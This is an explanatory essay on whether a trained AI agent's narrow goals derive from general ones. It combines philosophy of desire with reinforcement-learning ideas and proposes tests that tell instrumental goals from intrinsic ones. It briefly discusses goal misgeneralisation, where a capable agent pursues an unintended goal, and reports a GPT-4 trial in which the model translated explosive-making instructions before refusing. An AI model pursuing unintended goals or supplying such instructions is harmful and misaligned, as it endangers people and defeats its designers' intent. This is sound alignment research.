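# Whether a Trained Agent's Narrow Goals Derive from General Ones, and How to Test It

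## Background: goals, desires and trained agents

An artificial agent is a computer system that acts in an environment, such as a game, a warehouse or a web browser, and whose actions affect what it encounters next. Engineers rarely program an agent's goals directly. They train the agent, and it acquires goals of some sort in the process. AI safety researchers want to know what those goals are because they affect what the agent will do in situations its makers never tried. Another question is how the goals are related. A person who wants a salad usually wants it because of a more general desire, such as relief from hunger. A trained agent's narrow goals might likewise derive from general ones, or each might be independent of the others.

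Suppose an agent in a simulated maze reliably fetches red gems. It might want red gems and nothing further. It might want them as a means to something else, such as opening a door that requires a gem. Or it might want something broader, such as red things in general, of which red gems are one example. Its behaviour so far is consistent with all three possibilities.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment close to this case. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random spots in a maze, then moved it to mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line. Leaving aside runs in which the route to the gem went through the red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Anyone watching the training would have said that the agent wanted yellow lines. "Yellow things" turned out to be the better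 guess, but more watching in the original mazes would not have shown this.

A goal is a state of an agent that directs its behaviour towards an outcome. A machine could have a goal without being conscious, and "wanting" does not imply feeling here. Philosophers mostly write about desires, and their theories of desire are the natural place to start.

### Belief, desire and action

The usual philosophical account explains an action by a desire and a belief. Nora wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen, so she goes to the kitchen. If she learns there is none, the same desire leads her to go to the shop. Pettit (1998) points out in *Desire* that this account identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action, rather than by any particular feeling.

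The most widely held theory of desire defines it by its role in producing action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the theory's simplest version and its problems. In that version, to desire an outcome is to have a disposition to act so as to bring it about. This is too broad, because a woman who stutters has a disposition to stutter but hardly desires to. An improved version says that to desire an outcome is to have a disposition to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The philosopher Dennis Stampe offers a counterexample: a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may serve that way because of that belief, without wanting to double-fault. Some philosophers reply that a desire has the function of producing its outcome, whereas the player's anxious belief does not have the function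 of producing a double fault.

An agent that turns left at every junction has a disposition to turn left, but that alone doesn't show that it has a goal. Under the improved definition, a goal also requires flexibility. If the agent's beliefs about how to reach an outcome change, its actions should change to match. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat this as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching prevents it, whereas a mere habit does not combine with new knowledge in this way.

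According to other theories, desire requires pleasure, so a machine without feelings has no desires. We don't need to settle that dispute here, because the question about the gems is what directs the agent's behaviour, and we can ask that whether or not the agent feels anything.

One way to tell whether a machine has a goal in this sense is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and see whether this predicts its behavior correctly. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom any system that this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The paper applies the idea to a character in Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants run on a language model. The character's written description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident and asked what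 activities they would like, and little besides the party unifies those conversations.

The standard worry is that this method attributes goals too easily, since one can predict a thermometer the same way. Dennett replies that the attribution counts only where it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Richens, Rowland and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that whether a system has agency depends on the frame of reference used to measure it. A more pressing problem for the gem case is that good prediction may fail to single out one goal. "It wants red gems" and "it wants the door open" predict the agent's behaviour equally well until the agent can get one without the other. The method can therefore justify saying that an agent has goals without establishing which goals it has.

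### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is the kind of training that most clearly yields agents. It runs as a loop:

1. The agent observes its situation, and its policy produces an action. The policy is the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. In modern systems it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights.
2. The action changes the situation, and the training setup issues a number, the reward.
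3. An optimiser, which is an algorithm outside the policy, adjusts the weights so that actions which led to high reward become more likely in similar situations.
4. The loop repeats, often millions of times, over a range of situations known as the training distribution. Situations unlike those are out-of-distribution.

Some algorithms work through estimates of future reward. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains one of them, Q-learning, in which the system keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s: the total reward it can expect to follow. After every step it shifts that estimate in the direction of an error,

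R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation.

Suppose an agent can use a gem to open a door. Opening the door earns 10 points of reward, and nothing else earns any. All value estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update corrects the whole error. The first time the agent opens the door, the error is 10, so the estimate for opening doors rises to 10. The next time it picks up a gem, it receives no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for picking up gems rises to 9.

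Training produced that 9 because gems led to doors, but the number contains no record of the doors. If they stopped working tomorrow, it would stay at 9 until further training gradually lowered it. Other systems learn a model of their environment and use it to search ahead before acting, so correcting the model changes their choices at once. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe one called PlaNet. It generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead with a learned model of the environment, and scores the results with a learned model of reward. The environment model functions roughly as belief and the reward model roughly as desire. Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set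 of outcomes. When they wrote, it was an open question whether networks without separate models do this implicitly.

The training loop does not require the agent to represent the reward, let alone want it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines a person who presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the trash going in, and those computations were probably about trash. If the AI later works out what the button does, it will not necessarily try to press it. Turner also argues that selecting for agents that get high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because it selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner allows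 that an agent could come to want reward, most directly if it was already considering reward when making decisions and training then strengthened that habit.

The confusion is easy to make because the field often uses reward to define the goal of a task. One of the dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) is the hypothesis that all goals and purposes amount to maximising a reward signal. Abel and Ho suggest treating a reward function as a notation that uses numbers to represent a preference among policies. But in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is at least one way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward based only on the latest state can express.

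The forum post *Two notions of a goal* usefully distinguishes target states, which an agent's actions aim at, from success metrics, which measure how well the agent is doing. The post agrees with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but argues that reward is still a success metric that the agent optimises. The argument is most convincing for agents that keep learning while they act, since they must trade off pursuing their current targets against exploring for better ones. Once an agent's training has ended, only the target states direct its behaviour, and the question about the gems concerns these states.

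### Butlin's argument that these systems are agents

Butlin argues that such a system is literally an agent, starting from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. On Dretske's theory, behaviour is action when an internal state causes it, and when that link formed through learning because the state tracks some feature of the world. For example, a bird tries pecking at red pellets and finds them palatable. The visual state that goes with red pellets comes to trigger pecking, and pecking at them then counts as an action.

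Butlin objects that an image classifier would pass this test. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to label pictures through supervised learning, which means training on examples that come with the right answer. It developed internal patterns that track pandas, and these cause it to output "panda" because they track pandas. But AlexNet doesn't pursue anything, since its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and so it could never learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

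Butlin therefore adds the condition that the learning process must be sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs change later inputs must influence the process, and the process must work to promote some form of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. Q-learning meets this condition, as the gem's value of 9 illustrates. A system trained this way still qualifies after engineers freeze its weights, because its outputs result from that training. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word does not qualify. However, developers now usually follow that stage with reinforcement learning, and where this rewards whole sequences of actions, Butlin's reason for excluding language models no longer applies.

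Butlin accepts an awkward consequence of this account. If engineers used supervised learning to make a copy that behaves just as a reinforcement learner does, the copy would not be an agent, because it has the wrong history. On the dispositional definition of desire, the two would want the same things. The dispositional definition seems more useful for predicting behaviour, and history is useful mainly as evidence about what is inside the system now. Butlin also says that the account isn't meant to capture having a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) gives a richer status to systems that search ahead with a model, and argues that one may reasonably describe them as acting for reasons. This work makes it legitimate to ask what a trained agent's goals are, but it doesn't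 settle whether the agent in the maze is after gems or doors.

### How wide a goal is, and why the agent has it

People often confuse how general a goal is with why the agent has it. A narrow goal can direct behaviour in only a small range of situations, while a general goal can do so across many kinds of situation. An agent has an intrinsic goal (also called "terminal" or "final" in writing on AI alignment) for its own sake. It has an instrumental goal because it expects achieving it to bring about something else it wants. Narrow and general goals can each be either intrinsic or instrumental.

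| | Intrinsic | Instrumental |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A hockey fan wants one team to win. A maze agent seeks red gems and nothing beyond them. | A commuter wants a ticket for the 8.15 train. A maze agent seeks red gems because they open doors. |
| **General** | A person wants pleasure. A software agent seeks its user's approval in every task it does. | A person wants money. A robot seeks battery charge because all its other tasks need it. |

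How narrow or widespread a goal is does not settle whether someone wants it for its own sake. A hockey fan may want nothing from a win except the win, while most people who want money don't want it for itself. A single goal can also be both intrinsic and instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would otherwise lose sleep.

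The second question may barely apply to some agents. *Two notions of a goal* restricts the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals to agents that plan with ends and means, which would exclude a fruit fly that learns from reward but cannot plan. The Q-learning agent with its stored 9 is similar. Training explains why it picks up gems by way of the door, but the agent has no expectation about doors. Knowing how its goal arose is therefore not enough to settle whether that goal derives from a more general one, in the sense that the agent has and keeps the narrow goal because of the general one.

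The answer matters because agents that behave alike in training can behave differently afterwards. Suppose three agents that learned to collect red gems are placed in a maze where every door is already open. An agent that wants gems for themselves collects them as before. One that wants open doors, and can tell that they are open, ignores the gems. One that wants red things collects the gems and also a red fire extinguisher, an object it never saw in training. The agents would also respond differently to correction. Showing the agent that wants open doors that gems no longer open them would be enough to stop it collecting gems, but would make no difference to an agent that wants the gems themselves.

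Some of these differences are harmless. Others are cases of goal misgeneralisation, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) defines as a system staying capable in a new setting but pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues note that this can be worse than incompetence, because an incompetent agent risks accidents, while a capable one with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

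## The ways a general goal can explain a narrow one

Suppose one agent collects red gems to open doors, and another collects them because it wants red things. A more general goal explains the narrow one in both cases, but in different ways. Picking up a red gem causes a door to open, but it doesn't cause the agent to have a red thing, because having the gem is already having a red thing.

The claim that a narrow goal "comes from" a general one can mean at least six things. The narrow goal may be a means to the general one, an instance of it, or a way of making it more definite. In these three cases, the narrow goal derives from the general one. The general term may instead name a group of similar goals, a goal the agent used to have, or something that shaped the agent from outside. In these cases, the narrow goal could persist in an agent that has no general goal.

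### Means, instances and specifications

*Motivation to the Means* (Finlay, 2023) discusses a thirsty person who puts coins into a vending machine. The desire to insert coins is instrumental because the person expects the coins to produce a soda and would otherwise keep them. Likewise, the maze agent fetches gems because they open doors.

Even this familiar relation contains a puzzle, which Finlay takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Thirst alone doesn't explain putting a coin in a slot. The person also needs a belief about vending machines, and something must combine the belief with the thirst. The two together might move the person directly, or they might produce a second desire, to insert coins, which then moves the person. Finlay answers that wanting an end partly consists in being motivated towards whatever one believes to be a means to it, so the explanation needs nothing more.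 The difference matters for a trained agent because a separately stored desire for gems might outlast the desire for open doors. If the agent instead infers its need for a gem each time, no desire for gems remains once it stops wanting the door open.

The constitutive relation holds when getting the narrow thing is a way of having the general one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a drunken reveller wakes someone who feels like yelling but wants not to. If the reason is that the reveller might throw rocks at the window, keeping quiet is a means to an unbroken window. If the reason is instead a desire to be civil and tolerant, keeping quiet is an instance of civil behaviour, not a cause of it. Philosophers such as Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call a desire for such an instance a realizer desire. An agent that goes for a red gem because it wants red things has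 a realizer desire for the gem. No change in what causes what could make getting a red gem fail to satisfy the general desire. The agent could only discover that it was mistaken, for example because the gem is white and the lamp above it is red.

Specification starts from a goal that is too vague to act on. Someone wants dinner, considers what there is, and settles on mushroom risotto. A software assistant told to organise "something fun" for an office might settle on bowling and start phoning bowling alleys. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specification as a relation between two ends, and distinguishes it from applying a rule to a case and from reasoning about means. An earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), notes that it often helps to make an end more concrete before acting on it.

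This differs from a realizer desire only in degree. The person who wants to be civil already has a fair idea of what counts as civil. "Something fun" leaves much more open, so when the assistant chooses bowling, it partly decides what its goal now is. An equally good quiz night might then no longer satisfy that goal.

### Labels, histories and shared causes

The philosophers Church and Kazez (2009) answered a reader who asked whether most desires derive from a small set of fundamental ones. Kazez gave the example of a sudden hankering for raspberries. A person might want them for their own sake, and the desire need not result from any other desire. The desire still belongs to a natural class that includes wanting chocolate but not wanting to see a friend. The same kind of classification applies to an agent that has learned separately to collect gems, keys and coins. An observer can group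 all three goals under "collecting valuables", but the phrase describes the goals without explaining them.

Kazez calls the desire for raspberries an "instance" of a general type of desire, but a person can have this desire without wanting the type. This differs from keeping quiet in order to be civil, where keeping quiet is an instance of being civil and the person wants to be civil. Kazez also suspects that any list of fundamental human desires would be long, and that many specific desires would fit under several headings or none.

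In other cases a general goal produced the narrow one but no longer supports it. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, defended this idea against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few instincts. In his example, a sailor first goes to sea to earn a living, and years later, as a wealthy banker, craves the sea more than ever. The remaining bond between earning a living and craving the sea is, in Allport's phrase, "historical, not functional". Jennifer Church similarly argued that a child may begin with a few goals, such as eating and avoiding pain, but that it would be a mistake to assume an adult's love of music is a means to those.

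A goal can acquire this kind of history without ever having been a means to another goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example from Schroeder, in which a baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence often comes just before both. Schroeder proposes that reward-based learning can then make the baby want her presence for its own sake, whether or not it ever noticed that she was useful.

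The maze agent still stores a value of 9 for gems after the doors have stopped working, which is a rough machine counterpart to the motives Allport describes. But that value would fade with further training, whereas those motives survive years of contrary experience. One of Allport's examples is a businessman who has long been financially secure but works himself into ill health and sometimes back into poverty.

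Allport's evidence is uneven. Some of it is everyday stories like the sailor's, and some is animal experiments that may show only habit. Rats that had learned a task while hungry often kept doing it when full, and rats trained on a long, difficult path kept using it for a time even after learning a short one. The second group kept to a route rather than pursuing an outcome, and having a goal requires enough flexibility to change routes. The businessman who finds new ways to carry on his plans is a better example of a goal that has become independent.

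Finally, two goals may have a common cause that was never a goal of the agent. People like sugar and fear heights, plausibly because both traits helped their ancestors leave descendants, but a toddler with both traits has no goal of leaving descendants. Likewise, training that rewards finishing a level may strengthen both jumping over pits and dodging enemies, but the agent need not want reward or even want to finish the level.

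It is risky to infer a general goal from the usefulness of a narrow one. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and use, just as a bed's purpose comes from its makers and users and not from the wood. Achieving an end in a given environment requires certain conditions, so a system that pursues the end will tend to seek them. But Fourie adds that training, user inputs and infrastructure can also interact by chance to produce behaviour that merely resembles the pursuit of a means.

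### What each relation predicts

These relations matter in practice because they don't all predict the same behaviour. If we suspect that a general good explains why an agent pursues some narrow thing, three changes would help us check. The agent could learn that the narrow thing no longer leads to the general good, as when the gem in the maze stops fitting the lock. Someone could supply the general good in another way, such as by propping the door open. Or the general good could lose its value for the agent, so that it no longer cares whether doors are open. Experimenters use this last change to tell goals from habits, as Abel and Ho note.

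The table gives the predictions for an agent that understands the change, has no other reason to pursue the narrow thing, and gets no further training.

| Relation | The narrow thing no longer leads to the general good | The general good arrives another way | The general good loses its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Pursuit stops | Pursuit stops, if the supply is sufficient | Pursuit stops |
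| Constitutive | Impossible while the thing remains an instance; pursuit stops if the agent finds that it isn't one | Pursuit stops, if one instance is enough | Pursuit stops |
| Specification | The agent reconsiders its choice | Pursuit usually stops, but the agent may hold to its choice | Pursuit stops |
| Classification | Pursuit continues | Pursuit continues | Pursuit continues |
| Historical origin | Pursuit continues | Pursuit continues | Pursuit continues |
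| Common cause | Pursuit continues | Pursuit continues | Pursuit continues |

None of these changes can distinguish between classification, historical origin and common cause. Records of the agent's training might distinguish historical origin from common cause by showing whether a general goal was once present. Classification doesn't really compete with either of them, because Kazez's label is compatible with any account of where the desire for raspberries came from.

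Constitutive goals and specifications are also hard to tell apart. It can help to observe the agent before it decides, because an agent with a definite general goal should be able to rank unfamiliar options immediately, while one with a vague aim still has to work out what would satisfy it. Offering an equally good alternative after the agent has decided may also help, but an agent that refuses the quiz night may only be avoiding the work of phoning everyone again.

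The middle column needs care because some general goals have no upper limit. One soda may quench a thirst, but an agent that wants as many red things as possible will still want the gem after someone hands it a red ball. If it keeps pursuing the gem, that doesn't show that it wants gems for themselves. Devaluation gives a clearer answer here, if one can make red things worthless to the agent without also changing how it treats gems.

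Instrumental goals should also vary in strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a rational person's instrumental desire grows stronger as the desire behind it strengthens and as the means appears more useful. Suppose that an agent values an open door at 10 and the effort of fetching a gem at −1, and that a gem opens the door with probability *p*. Then fetching is worth 10*p* − 1, and the agent should give up once *p* falls below 0.1. An agent that wants gems only for their own sake should be indifferent to *p*. If an agent wants gems both for their own sake and to open doors, lowering *p* should weaken its pursuit without ending it. An experiment that records only whether the agent stops could easily miss this weakening.

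An independent goal can look derived in two kinds of case. The blog post *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009) describes one, in which someone wants to try an exotic fruit and expects it to taste novel and pleasant. If the person wants only the taste, any other source of it would do equally well. But the person might want that fruit for its own sake, with a desire that depends on the expectation and fades if the fruit disappoints. The post calls this a contingent desire. Like an instrumental desire, it lapses when the belief goes, so the left-hand column of the table can't distinguish the two. Offering a substitute can distinguish them, because a person who wants only the taste will accept another fruit, while a person with the contingent desire will still want the first one.

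In the other case, a change affects many goals at once. A stomach bug can put someone off raspberries and chocolate on the same day. The illness may have suppressed two separate desires, even though the result looks the same as if a general good behind both had lost its value. The same could happen in a neural network if two unrelated goals rely on shared parts.

### A formal definition of intention

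*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a precise definition of the outcomes an agent acts for. Informally, an agent intends an outcome if some alternative action would be just as good for the agent, were that alternative guaranteed to produce the outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

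The formal version uses a causal model with three kinds of variable: the agent's decision, chance events, and utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent. Let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative it could have followed. Let *Y* be a set of outcomes. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes in *Y* if, for some alternative π̂,

E<sub>π</sub>[utility] ≤ E<sub>π̂</sub>[utility, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π]

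and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. E stands for the expected value. The full definition also lets *Y* be fixed in some circumstances and not others, again with no more circumstances than necessary. This rules out lucky results that the agent could not have affected. If a viewer falls asleep with a video app running, a recommender system that maximises watch time benefits, but it did not intend that extra viewing.

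The condition about smaller sets handles actions with several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these would be enough alone. The charity also signs her up to its newsletter. If all four outcomes were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be just as good. The same would be true if only the first three were guaranteed, so under the definition she intends those three and not the newsletter.

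In the maze, for example, an agent can fetch a gem or stay where it is. Fetching the gem subtracts 1 from the value the agent gets. Holding the gem automatically opens a door, and lifting it rings a bell. One agent values an open door at 10 and another values having the gem at 10, so fetching is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to each. The table gives the value of staying put when someone guarantees one of the outcomes.

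| Guaranteed outcome | Value of staying, for the agent that values the door | Value of staying, for the agent that values the gem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The bell rings | 0 | 0 |
| The door is open | 10 | 0 |
| The agent has the gem | 10 | 10 |

An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it makes staying worth at least 9. Neither agent intends the bell, and both intend to have the gem, but only the first intends the door to be open. So if we know only that an agent intends to get the gem, we can't tell whether the gem is a means. We also have to check whether guaranteeing a later outcome, such as the open door, removes the agent's reason to fetch the gem.

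Ward and colleagues connect intention with the instrumental control incentive, Everitt and colleagues' formal account of instrumental goals. An agent has this incentive if it could benefit from using its decision to control an outcome, apart from the decision's other effects. Both intention and the incentive require a causal path from the decision through the outcome to utility. The bell fails this requirement because no path leads from it to utility. Such a path is not always enough for intention, though. Ward and colleagues prove that any diagram with such a path can be filled in with some numbers for which the agent intends the outcome, not that the agent intends it whatever the numbers are.

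"Instrumental" is broader here than in ordinary usage. Utility is a separate variable in the model, so even an outcome the agent wants for its own sake lies on a path to utility. The definition therefore separates what an agent acts for from side effects, but it does not by itself separate means from ends or from instances. For an agent that wants red things, guaranteeing the gem would make staying put worthwhile, and so would guaranteeing some red thing. The same is true of the gem and the door.

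All this requires knowing the agent's utility and its beliefs about what causes what. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition that avoids this requirement by fixing an outcome and checking whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent behaves optimally under every such intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain in utility. They then tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, telling it to get a user to say "banana" and that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4's written reasoning identified "monkey" as the necessary step. Once the user had said it, the model moved on to "banana", as one would expect if "monkey" were an instrumental goal.

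In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. On either explanation, the sentence meant to guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4 also changed something else that affected the response. The same can happen whenever a change in the table of predictions can only be made by telling a language model about it.

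### The miser

Misers are a hard case because several of the relations seem to fit them. Mill writes in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is at first no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people want it for what it buys. Some then come to want it for itself, and their desire to possess it can keep growing while the desires it could satisfy fade. Allport also uses the example of a miser, who may have learned thrift in dire necessity and hoards more as he ages, though the necessity has passed.

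Suppose the general good is the things money buys. Mill describes a miser for whom these things have already lost much of their value, while his hoarding has increased. By the table's criteria, this pattern rules out an instrumental desire for money, but it fits historical origin well.

But the result depends on which general good we choose. A miser might hoard out of a fear of poverty that no amount of money relieves. Money is then still a means to security, and the miser would keep hoarding even after losing interest in food and clothes. If the miser were guaranteed a comfortable income for life, believed the guarantee and hoarded less, that would show the hoarding was a means to security. If the miser believed the guarantee but hoarded as much as before, someone could still propose another good, such as status or a sense of control. Each test gives evidence only about the general good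 it changes, so a narrow goal that survives several tests may still derive from a good that nobody has thought of.

Mill's own account is constitutive, because he says money has become "part of happiness" for the miser. The miser who wants money for itself therefore still wants only happiness. G. E. Moore objects to this in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, so Moore asks whether the coins themselves are supposed to be part of the miser's pleasant feelings. Moore argues that Mill has treated a means to an end as part of that end, and so destroyed the distinction between means and ends on which his theory depends.

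Mill could reply that the enjoyment of owning money, not the money itself, is part of happiness. But then owning money looks like a means to enjoyment, and a miser should be willing to give up the hoard for a pill that gives the same enjoyment. Alternatively, happiness might consist of whatever a person wants for its own sake, which is close to Mill's description of it as "a concrete whole" made up of such elements. The miser would then refuse the pill, but "happiness" would only be a label for the miser's separate desires, like Kazez's classes, and wouldn't explain why the miser has any of them. Mill also held that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same fact. If so, no experiment could remove the pleasure and leave the desire, and no test could contradict the claim that people want only happiness.

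Allport's account also has a gap. The psychologist William McDougall asked why, if a means can turn into an end, well-practised skills such as walking and dressing don't become passions. Allport replied that a skill is motivating in itself only while a person is still mastering it. For example, a learner is eager to drive, but an experienced driver drives to get somewhere. Learning, craft and art stay absorbing because nobody finishes them. Hoarding is similar, because a hoard can always grow.

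Allport argues that a general law about how motives form doesn't require a general motive. The miser's motive can follow such a law without his having a general goal of finishing what he has started. In principle, this could be tested by offering him a different task to finish, such as a jigsaw puzzle. Someone who wanted completion as such should be content with the puzzle, but it is hard to imagine a miser accepting it in place of money.

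## Do people's specific desires all serve basic goods?

People eat, study, save and visit friends, and they may do all this for the sake of a few basic goods, or even a single one. A basic good is something people want for its own sake and in many forms, such as pleasure, health, company or knowledge. A miser, for example, may want money for security, for pleasure, or for its own sake. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people's specific desires all serve basic goods. Psychologists later devised experiments that bear on the question, and one kind works even on animals, which can't report their reasons.

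### The case for hedonism

The most ambitious unifying view is psychological hedonism, according to which people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of their own pain. It is a form of psychological egoism, the broader view that people ultimately want only their own good. Both are descriptive claims about human motivation, not claims about what people should want.

Using the account of practical reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, one can set out hedonism in four premises:

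1. Whenever people act intentionally, some desire of theirs moves them.
2. Every desire is either instrumental or intrinsic. (Writers on egoism usually call intrinsic desires "ultimate".)
3. A chain of instrumental desires can't go on forever or run in a circle, so it must end in an ultimate desire.
4. The only ultimate desires are for one's own pleasure and for the avoidance of one's own pain.

If all four are true, every specific desire derives from the desire for pleasure. Someone wants to walk to the espresso bar on Main Street because they want an espresso, and they want the espresso because they expect to enjoy it.

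Most people on both sides accept something like the first three premises, but these support the fourth less than they may seem to. Every chain of desires could end in an ultimate desire without all of them ending in the same one, just as every bus route in a city has a last stop but different routes can end at different stops.

The fourth premise therefore needs its own defence. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, collects the usual arguments for it and rejects them all. Whose motive it is doesn't determine what it is a motive for, so the fact that all my motives are mine doesn't show that I am always pursuing something for myself, as one argument claims. Another argument is that people often deceive themselves about why they act, and that someone who claims to act from duty may really want admiration. Feinberg finds no logical mistake here, but getting from "often" to "always" would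 take a great deal of evidence, which egoists had not supplied.

Another argument is that adults use rewards and punishments to teach children to share and tell the truth, so perhaps people behave well to gain pleasure and avoid pain. Feinberg answers that such teaching succeeds only if people come to do the right thing because it is right. A child who has learned only to avoid punishment will misbehave when sure of not being caught. Rewards may explain how someone came to value honesty without being the reason they value it now, as in Allport's cases of functional autonomy.

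Some philosophers think a desire's origin still matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, who call a desire for someone else's welfare "non-classical" altruism if reward-based learning produced it, even when the person now wants the other's welfare for its own sake. The label describes only how the desire arose, so we can't infer from it whether the person would stop helping if they learned that the rewards had ended.

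### Butler's stone

The most persuasive argument for hedonism starts from the fact that getting what one wants usually feels good. Joseph Butler, an English bishop and philosopher, used the same fact against hedonism in a sermon published in 1726. He argued that people enjoy eating food more than "swallowing a stone" because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. Since the enjoyment depends on the appetite, he concluded that the appetite is for the food itself and not for the enjoyment.

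Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, reconstructs Butler's argument from the premise that some things please us only because we already wanted them and then got them, to the conclusion that we sometimes want things themselves, as distinct from the pleasure they bring. The premise covers only some pleasures because a cool breeze or a colourful sunset can please a person who wanted neither. Henry Sidgwick reports in the *Methods of Ethics* that Butler also made the stronger claim that we could not pursue pleasure at all without desires for other things. The breeze is a counterexample to this too, since someone who has enjoyed one can go looking for another.

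Feinberg applies Butler's reasoning to a story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all men do good out of selfishness when they passed a sow whose piglets were about to drown. He stopped the coach, pulled the piglets out, and explained that he had done it for his own peace of mind. Feinberg replies that rescuing the pigs could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about them. His relief was therefore a result of getting what he wanted, not the thing he wanted.

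The philosopher Elliott Sober (1992) thinks this kind of argument does not refute hedonism, because Butler's premises concern what people want, whereas hedonism is a claim about why they want it. A hedonist can agree that Lincoln wanted the pigs to be safe, and add that he wanted this because he expected it to bring relief. Tilley distinguishes pleasure from the expectation of pleasure. The pleasure of eating comes after the desire to eat, but the expectation of that pleasure could come before the desire and produce it. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson give the same reply in *Unto Others* (1998). A course handout, *Altruism and hedonism* (2021), summarises their reply as saying that the hedonist can accept that people desire external things, provided that the desire for pleasure explains those desires.

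An ordinary case shows why the reply works. A driver who doesn't care about safety may fasten the seat belt to stop the warning chime. Fastening it brings relief because the chime was unpleasant, even though the driver had no prior desire to be belted for its own sake. The sow's squealing could have affected Lincoln in the same way. Feinberg would probably say that Lincoln was distressed about the pigs, not the noise, and this seems likely. But people can be distressed about something and want to fix it mainly to end their distress.

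The Scottish judge Lord Kames had tried to close the gap in the 1750s. He argued that if a good deed pleases me only because I want to do it, I can't expect any pleasure from it until I want to do it, so the desire must come before the expectation. Tilley judges this argument unsound as well, and exceptions are easy to find. Someone with no interest in birds may hear from friends that people who get interested in them have a wonderful time, take up birdwatching for that reason, and within a year badly want to see a kingfisher. Seeing one will give this person pleasure only because of a desire that developed after they began to expect pleasure from birdwatching.

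Butler's argument therefore doesn't refute hedonism, but Tilley argues that it is still valuable because it blocks an inference that convinces many people they intrinsically desire only pleasure. If fulfilling a desire produces the pleasure, we can explain why success feels good without supposing that anyone was aiming at the feeling. Feinberg borrows the psychologist William James's comparison to an ocean liner, which burns coal on every crossing even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

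Feinberg has two further arguments. One is that the word "pleasure" is ambiguous. If it means pleasant sensations, like those of a hot bath, hedonism is plainly false, because soldiers and martyrs have deliberately gone to agonising deaths. If it means the satisfaction of getting what one wants, hedonism is the claim that people desire only the satisfaction of their desires, which are themselves desires for satisfaction, and so on without end. But a hedonist can use "pleasure" to mean pleasant experiences more broadly, including relief, pride and amusement, which are not bodily sensations. We can recognise these experiences without first asking which desire they satisfy, so there is no regress. Martyrs are also less of a problem on this reading, since they may have dreaded the guilt of giving in or hoped for heaven.

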